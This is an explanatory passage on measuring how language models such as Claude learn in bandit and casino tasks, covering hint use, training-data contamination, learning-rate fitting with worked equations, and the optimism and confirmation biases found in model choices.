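An experimenter can supply prior knowledge instead of excluding it, and measure its effect. *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (Su, Ho and Gureckis, 2025) does this with a game in which the player makes 20 choices among five machines, called arms. The player may get a helpful hint ("arm 5 is the best"), a misleading one ("arm 2 is better than arm 4", when the reverse is true) or none. Any hint stays on the screen throughout. The program moves the payoffs from arm to arm between games and rewrites the hint to match, so the player cannot infer the answer from an arm's position or from memory of earlier games.

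Su and colleagues compared the players with an ideal learner that combines the hint with experience:

P(μ | history, hint) ∝ P₀(μ) × P(history | μ) × exp{γ × f(μ)}

Here μ is the five average payoffs, and P₀ is what the learner believes about them before the game. The function f is 0 where the hint is true and negative where it is false, and γ is the weight the learner gives to the hint. For "arm 1 is around 40", f is minus the distance between arm 1's average and 40. With γ at 0.1, an average of 50 starts out 0.37 times as likely as an average of 40. Because the payoffs have a variance of only 10, a single payoff of 50 makes an average of 50 about 55 times as likely as an average of 40.

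Without a hint, the first choice was right about 20% of the time, which is chance with five arms and confirms that the labels did not reveal the best one. Helpful hints improved people's choices and misleading ones made them worse. When the hint named the best arm, people chose it first but still used the next five to seven choices to try the others.

The only language model in the experiment was Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that researchers had trained to predict human choices in psychology experiments. It matched the 61 people's choices, including their habit of checking a good hint, much more closely than the ideal learner did. Centaur's success at imitating people is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot would weigh a hint against its own results.

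People, Centaur and the ideal learner all improved during games with a misleading hint. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that all three learned the hint was false, but in the example they print, a player could improve without learning that. The arms give average rewards of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70, and the hint wrongly ranks the arm averaging 20 above the one averaging 60. A player could believe the hint throughout the game and still discover that the arm averaging 70 is best. A false hint about which arm is best would be a better test.

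### What random payoffs cannot hide

When payoffs are random, a model can't recall the answer, but it can still recognize the experiment. A model trained on descriptions of reversal tasks may predict that the better machine will change, and one trained on studies of optimism bias may imitate the choices people made in them. Either could happen even if the sequence of payoffs is new.

In the Iowa gambling task, a model could get part of the answer by recalling the published design. Li and colleagues changed the wording and payoffs and rotated the order of the options, but they kept A and B as the losing decks, as in the published version. A model could therefore have started with C or D from memory. One could check whether its first card, drawn before any feedback, comes from those decks more than half the time. Zhang, Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the decks random names.

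*Machine Psychology* (2023) warns that many studies give models published tasks without even changing the wording. These tasks may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, so the paper recommends changing their wording, characters and order. It considers tasks newly generated by a program, as in most bandit experiments, less prone to contamination.

There is good evidence of contamination for fixed tests. According to *LogProber* (2024), most language models have memorized some short psychology tests, notably the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality and values. When the key word was removed from an item, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, and the average model 39%. When asked to answer to reach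 a target score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.1 points per item, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. Some of this could be comprehension rather than memory, and bandit tasks lack the fixed wording of a questionnaire.

There is less evidence on learning tasks. *Centaur* (2024) applied the LogProber method to every experiment in its training set, which includes bandit tasks. The method measures how quickly a text becomes predictable to a model, since a memorized text becomes easy to predict after very few words. No experiment showed signs of memorization. But the method detects only memorized wording, and a model could know an experiment from articles about it without having seen the prompt.

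Text versions of the experiments are also becoming more common. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes the 2017 instrumental learning study that Schubert and colleagues copied for their main casino task. A newer model could have been trained on both the game and its human results.

The most direct test of whether models act out known findings is *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026). It runs classic experiments from social psychology and decision-making, with or without naming them in the prompt, and with either textbook or invented content. In one experiment, several scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and the model answers next. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never gave the same wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named it, often after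 stating the correct answer. With invented symbols in place of lines, that figure was 39%.

Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46% of the time when the prompt named the textbook experiment and told the model to be agreeable. With invented content this fell to 4%, which suggests that the model was recalling a particular experiment. But invented content does not always prevent a model from relying on prior knowledge. In an experiment on whether people gamble more when a choice is described in terms of losses, gpt-oss-120B showed the human effect only when the prompt named the experiment, and the effect was stronger with invented content. The model may have learned the general finding and apply it to any suitable story.

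Bose points out that the name of an experiment may work as an instruction, since a model told that it is in a conformity study may take this as a request to conform. Giving models the wrong name would help test this, but Bose has not yet tried it. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 12 classic studies and found only limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results. None of Bose's experiments was a bandit task, so it is still unknown whether memory of human findings contributes to the learning biases of language models.

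### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests whether a new model learns in a game with two machines, K and R. One pays out on 75% of plays and the other on 25%. Each condition has 200 runs of 50 plays, and the sampling temperature is above zero so that answers can vary.

The researcher records the model's first choice between options K and R, before any payoff, in 200 runs that list K first and 200 that list R first. A model with no bias should pick K about half the time in both orders, though any rate from 43% to 57% could be due to chance. A model that picks K 80% of the time in both orders is biased toward the letter. One that picks K 80% of the time when K is listed first and 20% when it is listed second is biased toward the first position.

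Researchers can swap the labels, so that K is the better machine in one condition and R in the other. Suppose that over the last ten plays, the model chooses the better machine 95% of the time when it is labeled K and 65% of the time when it is labeled R. The average is 80%, well above chance, so the model is using the payoffs. The 30-point gap comes from the letters. A researcher who tested only the first condition would report nearly perfect learning.

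When feedback is uninformative, both machines pay out half the time, but the program still marks one at random as the "good" one. The model should choose the marked machine on half of all plays. If it chooses that machine more often, something in the prompt reveals which one is marked.

| First choice | Swapped labels | Uninformative feedback | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Better machine chosen under both labels | Marked machine chosen half the time | Learning from payoffs |
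| Mostly K | K chosen whether or not it is better | Mostly K | Preference for a letter, no learning |
| Mostly K | Better machine chosen, more often when it is K | Somewhat more K | Learning and a preference for a letter |
| Even | Better machine chosen half the time | Each run settles on one machine | Repeating early choices |
| Even | Better machine chosen under both labels | Marked machine chosen more than half the time | The prompt reveals the answer |

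Researchers should look at individual runs as well as averages. When both planets were equally rewarding in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 chose X on 61% of visits at the least random setting, but in almost every run it settled on one planet or the other. Its tendency to stick with a planet within a run was therefore much stronger than its overall preference for X.

These three tests would not detect a model that imitates how a human participant is expected to play. To check for this, the researcher could use Bose's method and rerun the game with a prompt that names the original experiment. If the model then learned more from gains and less from losses, this would show that prior knowledge of the human result can change its play. The version without the name would then need new wording and a new design before researchers could trust its learning rates.

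## How is a learning rate estimated from a series of choices?

The record of a game contains only choices and payoffs, so researchers have to infer the learning rate. They write an equation for how the player might learn and choose, then calculate how probable the recorded choices would be under different learning rates. They keep the rates that make those choices most probable.

### Two learning rates

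Schubert and colleagues fitted both the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule and the variant with two learning rates, the two-rate model, to Claude 1.2's choices. The two-rate model is:

V(new) = V(old) + α+ × (r − V(old)), if r is above V(old)

V(new) = V(old) + α− × (r − V(old)), if r is below V(old)

If the two rates are equal, the rule is the same as the ordinary one. The player has an optimism bias if α+ is higher and a pessimism bias if α− is higher.

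In the main casino game, each machine paid 0.5 dollars or nothing. Schubert and colleagues started every estimate at the average payoff, 0.25. Their fitted rates averaged 0.86 for α+ and 0.08 for α−. A win on an untried machine therefore produces a prediction error of 0.25 and raises the estimate by 0.86 × 0.25, to 0.465. If the machine then pays nothing, the error is much larger, at −0.465, but the estimate falls only to about 0.428. It would take eight losses in a row to bring the estimate below 0.25, whereas one would be enough with a single rate of 0.5.

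The starting value is an assumption, and it affects what can be learned from the data. If the estimates started at zero, a loss on an untried machine would produce no prediction error and therefore no evidence about α−.

### From estimates to choices

A player who always chose the higher estimate would be easy to refute, since a single exception would do it. Researchers therefore add a choice rule that allows exceptions. The usual one is softmax, which for two machines A and B is:

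P(A) = exp(β × V(A)) / [exp(β × V(A)) + exp(β × V(B))]

P(A), the probability of choosing machine A, depends only on the gap between the two estimates and on β, the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the player chooses at random. If A's estimate is 0.1 higher than B's, the player chooses A 62% of the time when β is 5 and 88% of the time when β is 20.

This β is separate from the sampling temperature, which was zero for Claude. The randomness in the softmax rule represents everything about the choices that the estimates don't predict, such as a preference for certain letters.

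### The probability of a whole record

Suppose a player chooses machine K over machine R four times in a row, and the first three choices bring a win and two losses. The table gives the probability of each choice under two sets of learning rates, with β at 10. The player never tries R, so the estimate for R stays at 0.25.

| Choice | Outcome | Estimate of K before the choice (α+ = 0.86, α− = 0.08) | Probability of choosing K | Estimate of K before the choice (single α = 0.5) | Probability of choosing K |
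|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | loss | 0.465 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.78 |
| 3 | loss | 0.428 | 0.86 | 0.188 | 0.35 |
| 4 | – | 0.394 | 0.81 | 0.094 | 0.17 |

The likelihood of the record is the product of the four probabilities. It is 0.31 with the unequal rates and 0.023 with the single rate, so the unequal rates make this record about 13 times as probable. No single rate, with any β, gives these four choices a higher probability than tossing a coin would (0.0625). In the one-rate model, a win followed by a loss always leaves K slightly below 0.25, which makes R the likelier choice just when the player stays with K. However, a player who merely repeats its choices would produce the same record.

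A full run of the casino game has 96 choices spread over four casinos, so the equation has to cover eight machines. If each choice were made by coin toss, any particular series of 96 would have a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸. As Wilson and Collins explain, computers can round such small numbers down to zero, so fitting programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

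### Priors and the search for the best values

The simplest method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameter values that make the record most probable. It can give absurd answers when the record is short. In the four-choice example, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so the best-fitting β is infinite. Many learning rates would then fit equally well, as long as they kept K's estimate above R's.

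Schubert and colleagues used maximum a posteriori fitting, which also considers how plausible the values were before anyone saw the choices. Their program looked for the values that minimize:

−ln p(θ) − Σ ln p(aₙ | θ)

θ stands for the three parameters α+, α− and β, and p(θ) is the prior, which is how plausible we consider their values before seeing the choices. The sum is over all choices aₙ in the run.

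The priors come from *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), a brain-imaging study in which 17 people played a two-step task. The researchers wanted priors that were only weakly informative about the values seen in earlier work and that tapered off smoothly at the parameters' limits. They used the priors only to compare models, and fitted the parameters by maximum likelihood.

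The prior for a learning rate α is a Beta(1.1, 1.1) distribution, which is almost flat. Its density is proportional to α^0.1 × (1 − α)^0.1, so a learning rate of 0.01 has 72% of the density of a rate of 0.5. A few informative choices can easily outweigh that difference.

The prior for β is a gamma distribution with parameters 1.2 and 5. If the 5 is the scale, as seems likely, the distribution peaks at 1 and has a mean of 6. The density is then about six times lower at a β of 20 than at 10, which is enough to keep the estimate of β from growing without bound when the record of choices is short. The prior is stricter when payoffs are small, because β must be twice as large to produce the same choices when machines pay half a dollar instead of a dollar.

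The program starts with some values and adjusts them step by step to improve the fit. It can get stuck at values that fit better than nearby ones but are not the best overall. Schubert and colleagues therefore repeated the search 100 times for each run, which took between ten seconds and three minutes on a desktop computer. They averaged the results over the 50 runs, much as a psychologist would average over 50 participants.

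Researchers can test such a method by parameter recovery. They simulate players with known learning rates, fit the simulated choices, and check whether the fitted rates match the known ones. When Wilson and Collins did this for the one-rate model with 1,000 choices per player, the fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones. Agreement was worse when β was below 1 or above 10, partly because players with very high β behave almost identically. Schubert and colleagues do not report a recovery test for their runs of 96 choices.

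### Where unequal rates lead in the long run

An optimistic player who keeps playing the same machine will eventually overestimate it by a predictable amount. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz calculate such long-run estimates in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by finding the value at which an estimate stops changing on average. They credit the approach to earlier work by Cazé and van der Meer.

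Suppose a machine pays R with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. A win raises the estimate V by α+ × (R − V), and a loss lowers it by α− × V. The average change per play is therefore:

p × α+ × (R − V) − (1 − p) × α− × V

Setting this to zero and solving for V gives:

V = pα+R / (pα+ + (1 − p)α−)

When the two learning rates are equal, they cancel out and V is pR, the machine's true average payoff. With rates of 0.86 and 0.08 and a payoff of 0.5, V settles near 0.39 for a machine that wins 25% of the time, compared with a true average of 0.125. For a machine that wins 75% of the time, V settles near 0.485, compared with a true average of 0.375.

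Lefebvre and colleagues point out that long-run estimates depend only on the ratio of the two rates. Here the ratio is 10.75 and multiplies the odds of winning, so the player values a machine with odds of 1 to 3 as if its odds were almost 11 to 3.

The player still ranks the two machines correctly, but the gap between their estimated values shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.09. With β at 10, a player with accurate estimates would choose the better machine 92% of the time, and the optimistic player about 72% of the time.

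These figures are averages. After any win, the optimistic player's estimate jumps to at least 0.43, then declines slowly until the next win. The formula also assumes that the player keeps playing the machine. Someone who starts with the 25% machine and wins may well keep playing it, since the estimate will fall below the other machine's starting value only after eight straight losses, which has about a 10% chance of happening on the next eight plays. But if the player abandons a machine, its estimate stops changing.

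### One rate or two?

The two-rate model includes the one-rate model as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse. Researchers therefore need to know whether the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameter. Schubert and colleagues used the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood of the record at the fitted values. A lower BIC is better. With 96 choices, each extra parameter adds ln 96, or about 4.56 points, so the second learning rate lowers the BIC only if it makes the record more than about 9.8 times as probable.

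The BIC approximates the model evidence, which is the probability of the record averaged over all the parameter values the prior allows. Wilson and Collins explain that this average automatically penalizes extra parameters. A model with more parameters has more possible settings, most of which predict the record badly unless the extra parameters are needed.

If the two models are equally plausible at the outset, their BIC scores can be converted into a posterior probability:

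P(two rates) = exp(−BIC₂/2) / [exp(−BIC₁/2) + exp(−BIC₂/2)]

BIC₁ is the score of the one-rate model and BIC₂ that of the two-rate model. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. For a single run to reach 0.94, the average that Schubert and colleagues report for Claude, the two-rate model's BIC must be better by about 5.5 points. To achieve this, it must assign the full series of 96 choices a probability about 150 times as high as the one-rate model does, which is an average improvement of only about 5% per choice.

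The average of 0.94 may differ from the probability in a typical run. The two-rate model still gets a probability of about 0.09 when the second rate brings no improvement, so this average over 50 runs could come from about 47 runs with probabilities close to 1 and three in which the second rate did not help.

The probability also covers only the models that the researchers compared, and Wilson and Collins point out that there are always infinitely many others that nobody has tried. A posterior probability of 0.94 means that two rates describe the choices much better than one, not that there is a 94% chance that Claude learns at two rates.

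### Fitting all the runs together

Other researchers fit all the runs at once with hierarchical Bayesian methods. Each run still has its own learning rate and β, but the researchers assume that these values are drawn from a distribution for the whole group, which they estimate at the same time. If a run contains little information, its estimates move towards the group average instead of going to an extreme. The method also gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one.

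Li and colleagues used this approach for the Iowa gambling task, and Wang and colleagues used it for their game with planets X and Y. Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate, so their results can't reveal an optimism bias. The group's learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets were equally good, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one was better. They capped β at 5, and the estimate was practically at that limit in almost every condition.

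Wilson and Collins warn that an estimate at the edge of its permitted range often signals a problem. Wang and colleagues interpret the high β as a real feature of the language models, which chose almost deterministically. But they also say that a richer equation, such as one with a term for perseveration, might show that the original was wrong.

A simple calculation supports the second possibility. Wang and colleagues started both estimates at zero. Suppose gold counts as 1 and no gold as 0, and a language model keeps visiting a planet with gold on 25% of visits. Its estimate for that planet will average 0.25, while the estimate for the unvisited planet stays at zero. With β at 5, the softmax rule then gives it only about a 78% chance of choosing the same planet again. At the least random sampling settings, the language models stayed far more often than that. The limit on β therefore kept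 the equation from matching their behavior, and it may have distorted the learning rates as well.

### What a fitted rate describes

A fitted learning rate summarizes a series of choices, and its value depends on the equation, the starting values and the priors. The values of 0.86 and 0.08 are estimates from Claude's choices, and no one has observed either quantity inside the model.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could produce the pattern, and they propose two experiments to check. Both require finding the neurons in a language model that respond to positive and negative prediction errors, if such neurons exist. In one experiment, researchers would disable the neurons for negative errors and see whether the optimism bias grows. In the other, they would swap the activity of the two groups and see whether the bias turns into pessimism.

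## Do language models learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones?

In the casino games of Schubert and colleagues, Claude 1.2 learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones about machines it had chosen, and more from bad outcomes about machines it had passed over. When someone else was playing, it seemed to weight good and bad outcomes equally. Each result comes from a separate experiment and matches an earlier finding about people.

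### Good news and bad news in people

People who estimate their risk of cancer or their salary after graduation tend to revise the estimate more after good news than after bad news. In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) asked whether the same happens in a simple game with meaningless symbols. Schubert and colleagues copied this game for their first experiment.

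Fifty people did the task in a brain scanner. They saw each of four pairs of symbols 24 times and chose one symbol each time. Each symbol paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the times it was chosen, and otherwise paid nothing. In two of the pairs, one symbol paid more often than the other. In the third pair both symbols paid 25% of the time, and in the fourth both paid 75% of the time.

The two-rate model fit the choices better than the one-rate model, with an average BIC of 93.6 against 99.4. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.36 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.22 for worse-than-expected ones. In a second experiment, 35 other people lost 50 cents where the first group had received nothing, and their rates were 0.45 and 0.18. The bias therefore also appears when the bad outcome is a loss rather than a missed reward.

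The averages combine two different groups. For 25 of the first 50 people, a single learning rate was enough, and their fitted rates for good and bad outcomes were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.41. For the other 25, the optimists, the rates were 0.27 and 0.04. Selecting people whom two rates fit better was bound to produce a larger gap, but the higher rate could have been the one for bad outcomes. The optimists' rate for good outcomes was no higher than other people's. Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from discounting bad news rather than overreacting to good news, though they advise some caution because the optimists also chose less randomly.

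Both halves chose the better symbol about equally often, on 78% and 74% of trials. But when both symbols gave a reward only 25% of the time, the optimists picked their favorite on 73% of trials, while the others picked theirs on 62%. An optimist who gets an early win from a poor symbol is slow to give it up, although a player who repeats choices out of habit would behave in much the same way.

The optimists also had stronger prediction-error signals in the striatum, a part of the brain's reward system. These brain scans provide evidence beyond the participants' choices, and nobody has anything comparable for Claude. But every win in this game was also a positive prediction error, so we cannot tell from the scans whether the optimists reacted more to the money or to the surprise.

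Other studies of people disagree, and *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers have reached no consensus on the direction of the asymmetry. Lefebvre and colleagues mention one study with the opposite result and suggest that it may differ because it involved Pavlovian conditioning.

### Claude in the four casinos

In Claude's version, each casino stands for one pair of symbols, with the same chances of winning and the same number of choices. The table shows Claude's fitted rates beside those of the human players.

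| Player | α+ | α− | α+ divided by α− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.2, 50 runs | 0.86 | 0.08 | 10.8 |
| 50 people, win or nothing | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| The 25 optimists among them | 0.27 | 0.04 | 6.8 |
| The other 25 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 35 people, win or lose | 0.45 | 0.18 | 2.5 |

Claude's bias toward good outcomes is much stronger than the average person's. The ratio of its two learning rates is closer to that of the optimistic half of the human players than to the human average. Like those players, Claude learns almost nothing from bad outcomes. But its learning rate for good outcomes (α+) is about three times theirs, so only 14% of its old estimate remains after a win.

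In the preprint of the same paper, Schubert and colleagues name the model as Claude 1.3 and report slightly different rates, 0.87 and 0.10. Both versions report the same fall in regret, with the same test statistic, so they most likely refitted the same choices and corrected the model's name. The difference in rates is too small to affect the conclusion.

### How well did Claude learn the first game?

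The first experiment leaves some doubt about whether Claude learned much, and its learning rates are less interesting if it didn't. Schubert and colleagues report that Claude's regret, averaged over runs and casinos, fell from 0.09 dollars on the first trial to 0.05 on the last. They describe the improvement as similar to that of people.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the design. In the two casinos with equal machines, regret is always zero. In the other two, the worse machine pays 0.25 dollars less per visit on average, so a player who chooses at random loses an average of 0.125 dollars per visit there, or 0.0625 across all four casinos. Claude had no information about the machines on its first visit to a casino, so its regret should have been close to 0.0625. A value of 0.09 would mean it picked the worse machine on about 72 of the 100 first visits to unequal casinos, which is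 very unlikely by chance with random letters in a random order.

The last figure is also odd. A regret of 0.05 would mean that Claude chose the better machine on only 60% of its last visits to the unequal casinos, while people in the original study chose it about 76% of the time over the whole game. But in CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave nearly the same game to seven well-known models, including Claude 1, and all seven scored well by human standards.

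Schubert and colleagues define regret only in words, and they may have calculated it in a way that their definition doesn't make clear. Until someone checks the calculation against their published code, it remains uncertain how well Claude learned in this experiment.

The fitted learning rates don't depend on the regret figures. But if Claude really chose the better machine only 60% of the time, its rates come from a player that often got stuck on the wrong one. The next two experiments give clearer evidence about a model that learned.

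### Payoffs from the machine not chosen

Lefebvre and colleagues could not tell whether people learn more from a good outcome because it is pleasant or because it confirms that they chose well. One way to find out is to show players what the machine they didn't choose would have paid. If it would have won, that is good news about the machine, but it suggests that the player made the wrong choice.

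Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues published experiments of this kind on people in 2020. Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make* reports that people learned more from the symbol they had chosen when it gave a reward, and more from the other symbol when choosing it would have lost them a point.

Schubert and colleagues adapted this design for Claude. They ran the experiment 24 times, each time with 16 casinos and 40 visits per casino, and gave the model a separate prompt for each casino. Each play won or lost one point. In half of the casinos, plays on the two machines won 90% and 60% of the time, and in the rest, 40% and 10%. In half of the casinos, the prompt included only the result of the machine played. In the other half, it also included the result the other machine would have given, with a note that this result would not count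 toward the total.

They then fitted an equation with four learning rates, one each for positive and negative prediction errors on the chosen and unchosen machines. Claude again had a higher rate for positive errors on the chosen machine, but it had a higher rate for negative errors on the unchosen one. Both differences were statistically clear.

The result suggested a simpler equation with two rates, one for outcomes that support the choice (αC) and one for outcomes that count against it (αD):

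| | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen machine | αC | αD |
| Unchosen machine | αD | αC |

A player whose αC is higher than its αD has a confirmation bias. Suppose αC is 0.4, αD is 0.1, and both estimates start at zero. The player picks machine H and wins a point, and machine E would have lost one. The estimate for H rises to 0.4 and the estimate for E falls to −0.4, which puts H ahead by 0.8. If H had lost and E would have won, the estimates would have moved to −0.1 and 0.1, putting E ahead by 0.2. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but it moves the gap four times as far when it favors the player's choice.

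The simpler equation got an average posterior probability of 0.93 against the one with four rates, but the BIC strongly favors the simpler equation because it penalizes extra parameters. Claude made 160 choices of its own per run in the casinos with full feedback. With that many choices, an equation with two fewer parameters would get a probability of about 0.99 if both equations fitted equally well. The 0.93 therefore shows that merging four rates into two worsens the fit only a little, while the evidence for the bias itself is the gap between the rates.

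It is also unclear whether the fitted equation included all the results Claude saw. On half of the visits, someone else was playing and Claude only saw the results. Schubert and colleagues write in one place that they ignored these visits for this analysis, and in another that they did not give them separate learning rates. If the equation left those results out, it omitted half of the evidence in Claude's prompt, which could have distorted the estimated learning rates.

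Claude learned this game, so its strong confirmation bias evidently didn't stop it from finding the better machine. Its final regret was 0.07 with partial feedback and 0.02 with full feedback. The better machine in each casino gave 0.6 points more per visit on average, so choosing at random would give a regret of 0.3. If regret is in points, Claude was choosing the better machine about 88% of the time with partial feedback and 97% with full feedback by the end.

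### When someone else plays

Chambon's team also tested whether the bias depends on having made the choice. On some trials, people pressed a key to select a symbol the computer had chosen for them. The team tested about a hundred people in four experiments, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris. Participants gave good outcomes more weight only when they had chosen freely, and weighted gains and losses equally after imposed choices.

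According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, the bias was the same whether rewards were common or rare, and whether people chose by acting or by holding back. Chambon's team took the second result to mean that the bias depends on the decision rather than the movement.

For Claude's version, Schubert and colleagues used 12 casinos and showed only the result of the machine played. In six of them, Claude played all 40 visits. The other six had 80 visits, 40 of which were played by "someone else", according to the prompt. This other player used both machines equally often to avoid steering Claude towards either, and their winnings didn't count toward Claude's total. Schubert and colleagues again did 24 runs.

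Watching another player helped Claude. Its final regret was 0.02 in the casinos where it could do this and 0.07 in those where it could not. People in the matching experiment ended at 0.07 even with this extra information.

On its own visits, Claude had learning rates of 0.36 for positive prediction errors and 0.08 for negative ones. For the visits Claude only watched, Schubert and colleagues compared two equations, one with a single learning rate and one with separate rates for good and bad results. The single-rate equation had an average posterior probability of 0.78. They conclude that Claude weighs good and bad outcomes equally when someone else made the choice.

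The evidence for equal weighting is weaker than the evidence for the bias. The BIC again favors the simpler equation by default. Claude made 240 choices per run in these casinos, so if a second rate for the watched visits had not improved the fit, the simpler equation would have had a probability of about 0.94. Its average probability was 0.78, so the second rate noticeably improved the fit in some runs. Schubert and colleagues do not report the two separately fitted rates, which would show whether the watched visits had no bias or a smaller and noisier one.

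The comparison with people is also looser here than in the other two experiments. The human players pressed the key themselves, whereas Claude was told that somebody else was playing, and it received no reward. So Claude's learning might have changed because it hadn't made the choice, hadn't carried it out or didn't receive the points. The second experiment is some evidence against the last explanation, since Claude learned unequally from the unchosen machine's good and bad payoffs even though those didn't count toward the total either.

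The prompt is a language model's only record of who played, so the difference between its own visits and another player's is partly a matter of wording. A direct test would keep the list of results fixed and change only the player, from "you" to "someone else". In Schubert and colleagues' experiment, the two kinds of visit differed in other ways too. Claude mostly visited the machine it already preferred, while the other player divided visits evenly. A habit of repeating its own choices would also affect only the visits that the prompt attributes to Claude.

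Claude's learning rate for positive errors was 0.86 in the first experiment and 0.36 in this one, while its rate for negative errors was 0.08 in both. A model's learning rate can therefore vary between tasks. The first game mixed four casinos in one prompt and paid half a dollar or nothing, whereas this one had a single casino per prompt and took away points for losses. Any of these changes could have lowered the rate for positive errors.

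### Other models and other games

Schubert and colleagues repeated the first experiment with seven more models: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4, and four versions of Meta's Llama 2. All seven had a significantly higher learning rate for positive prediction errors than for negative ones. They also gave Claude 1.2 six variants of the game, with two, three or four machines per casino and payoffs of either 1 and 0 or 0.5 and −0.5. The bias appeared in every variant, including those in which a bad outcome cost money.

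These checks make it unlikely that the result is specific to one model or one set of payoffs, but they cover only the first experiment. The reversal for unchosen machines and the apparent lack of bias when someone else plays both come from tests of Claude 1.2 alone.

The four Llama 2 models allowed a rough test of what affects the size of the bias. Two have 7 billion parameters and two have 70 billion, and each size comes in a base version and a chat version that Meta trained further on human feedback. Schubert and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the size of the bias, α+ − α−, in which training on human feedback was associated with an increase of 0.21 and each extra billion parameters with a decrease of 0.0043. The predicted bias of a 70-billion-parameter model is therefore about 0.27 smaller than that of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training.

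Both effects were statistically significant, but they come from repeated runs of four related models, so we can't tell how widely they hold. Two sizes are too few to show whether the effect of size is a steady trend. The chat versions also differ from the base versions in more than human feedback, because Coda-Forno and colleagues list them as having been trained on conversations too. Schubert and colleagues warn against applying the result to GPT-4 or Claude. The regression is not a sound basis for predicting the bias of a current model, which is likely to be larger and more heavily trained on feedback.

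CogBench provides further evidence that the bias was common among models of that period. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same four pairs of win probabilities and a similar casino prompt, with payoffs of one dollar or nothing and ten runs per model. Six of the seven best-known models had a very strong optimism bias, and the exception was Google's text-bison. All seven scored well, so a model could have the bias and still play this game well.

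CogBench is not a fully independent replication of the work by Schubert and colleagues. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz worked on both papers, and the papers tested some of the same models. Both also fitted the two-rate model to choices in a casino game of the same length, so any flaw in that method would affect both. But CogBench fitted the rates by maximum likelihood, which uses no priors, so the priors that Schubert and colleagues used are unlikely to have produced the bias.

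### Newer models

All of these models came out between 2022 and early 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the three casino experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, and the newer studies mostly ask different questions. The models that Wang and colleagues tested rarely left a planet after a visit without gold. A player who learns little from bad outcomes would behave this way, but so would one who learns slowly in general, and an equation with a single learning rate cannot distinguish the two. Li and colleagues fitted one equation with separate sensitivities to reward and punishment, which is related to fitting two learning rates in a slot-machine game but not the same. In the later planet game, where the better planet changes during the run, a player who discounts losses should be slow to adapt.

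The evidence also comes from a narrow setting. Schubert and colleagues describe their experiments as highly controlled and leave open whether the same patterns appear in more natural ones. A model that learns little from losing on a slot machine might still respond strongly to a failed software test or a user's correction, where the feedback usually shows what went wrong.

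## Is the asymmetry in learning, or in repeating past choices?

Researchers can mistake a habit of repeating choices, called perseveration, for an optimism bias. Suppose a player learns equally from wins and losses but also tends to replay the last machine it chose. It will often stay with a machine after a loss, even when the loss has lowered its estimate of that machine below its estimate of the other. The two-rate model has no term for perseveration, so it can fit this behavior only with a low learning rate for losses, which makes the player appear to ignore bad news.

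The same problem arises with full feedback, which also shows the result of the machine the player didn't choose. If that machine would have won and the player still doesn't switch, the player appears to discount its good outcomes. Perseveration can therefore produce the whole pattern of confirmation bias in someone who learns equally from good and bad outcomes.

### Adding repetition to the equation

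Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, use a choice trace to separate the two processes. The trace T records how much the player has been choosing each option lately, regardless of what it paid:

Chosen option: T(new) = T(old) + τ × (1 − T(old))

Unchosen option: T(new) = T(old) + τ × (0 − T(old))

The parameter τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old choices fade. At τ = 1, only the last choice counts. The choice rule then combines the traces with the estimated values:

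P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp{−β × (V(A) − V(B)) − ρ × (T(A) − T(B))}]

Here ρ is the strength of the habit, and the rule is the ordinary softmax when ρ = 0. With τ at 0.38 and ρ at 4, a player who values both machines equally repeats a choice 82% of the time after making it once and 97% after making it four times in a row. The combined model uses this choice rule with two learning rates, so it allows for both a learning bias and a habit.

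The four-choice record from the earlier worked example shows how hard it is to tell them apart. The player chose machine K four times in a row, and the first three choices brought a win and two losses. With β at 10 and both estimates starting at 0.25, the probability of those choices is:

| Explanation | Settings | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | α = 0.5 | 0.023 |
| Two learning rates | α+ = 0.86, α− = 0.08 | 0.31 |
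| One learning rate and perseveration | α = 0.5, τ = 0.38, ρ = 4 | 0.33 |

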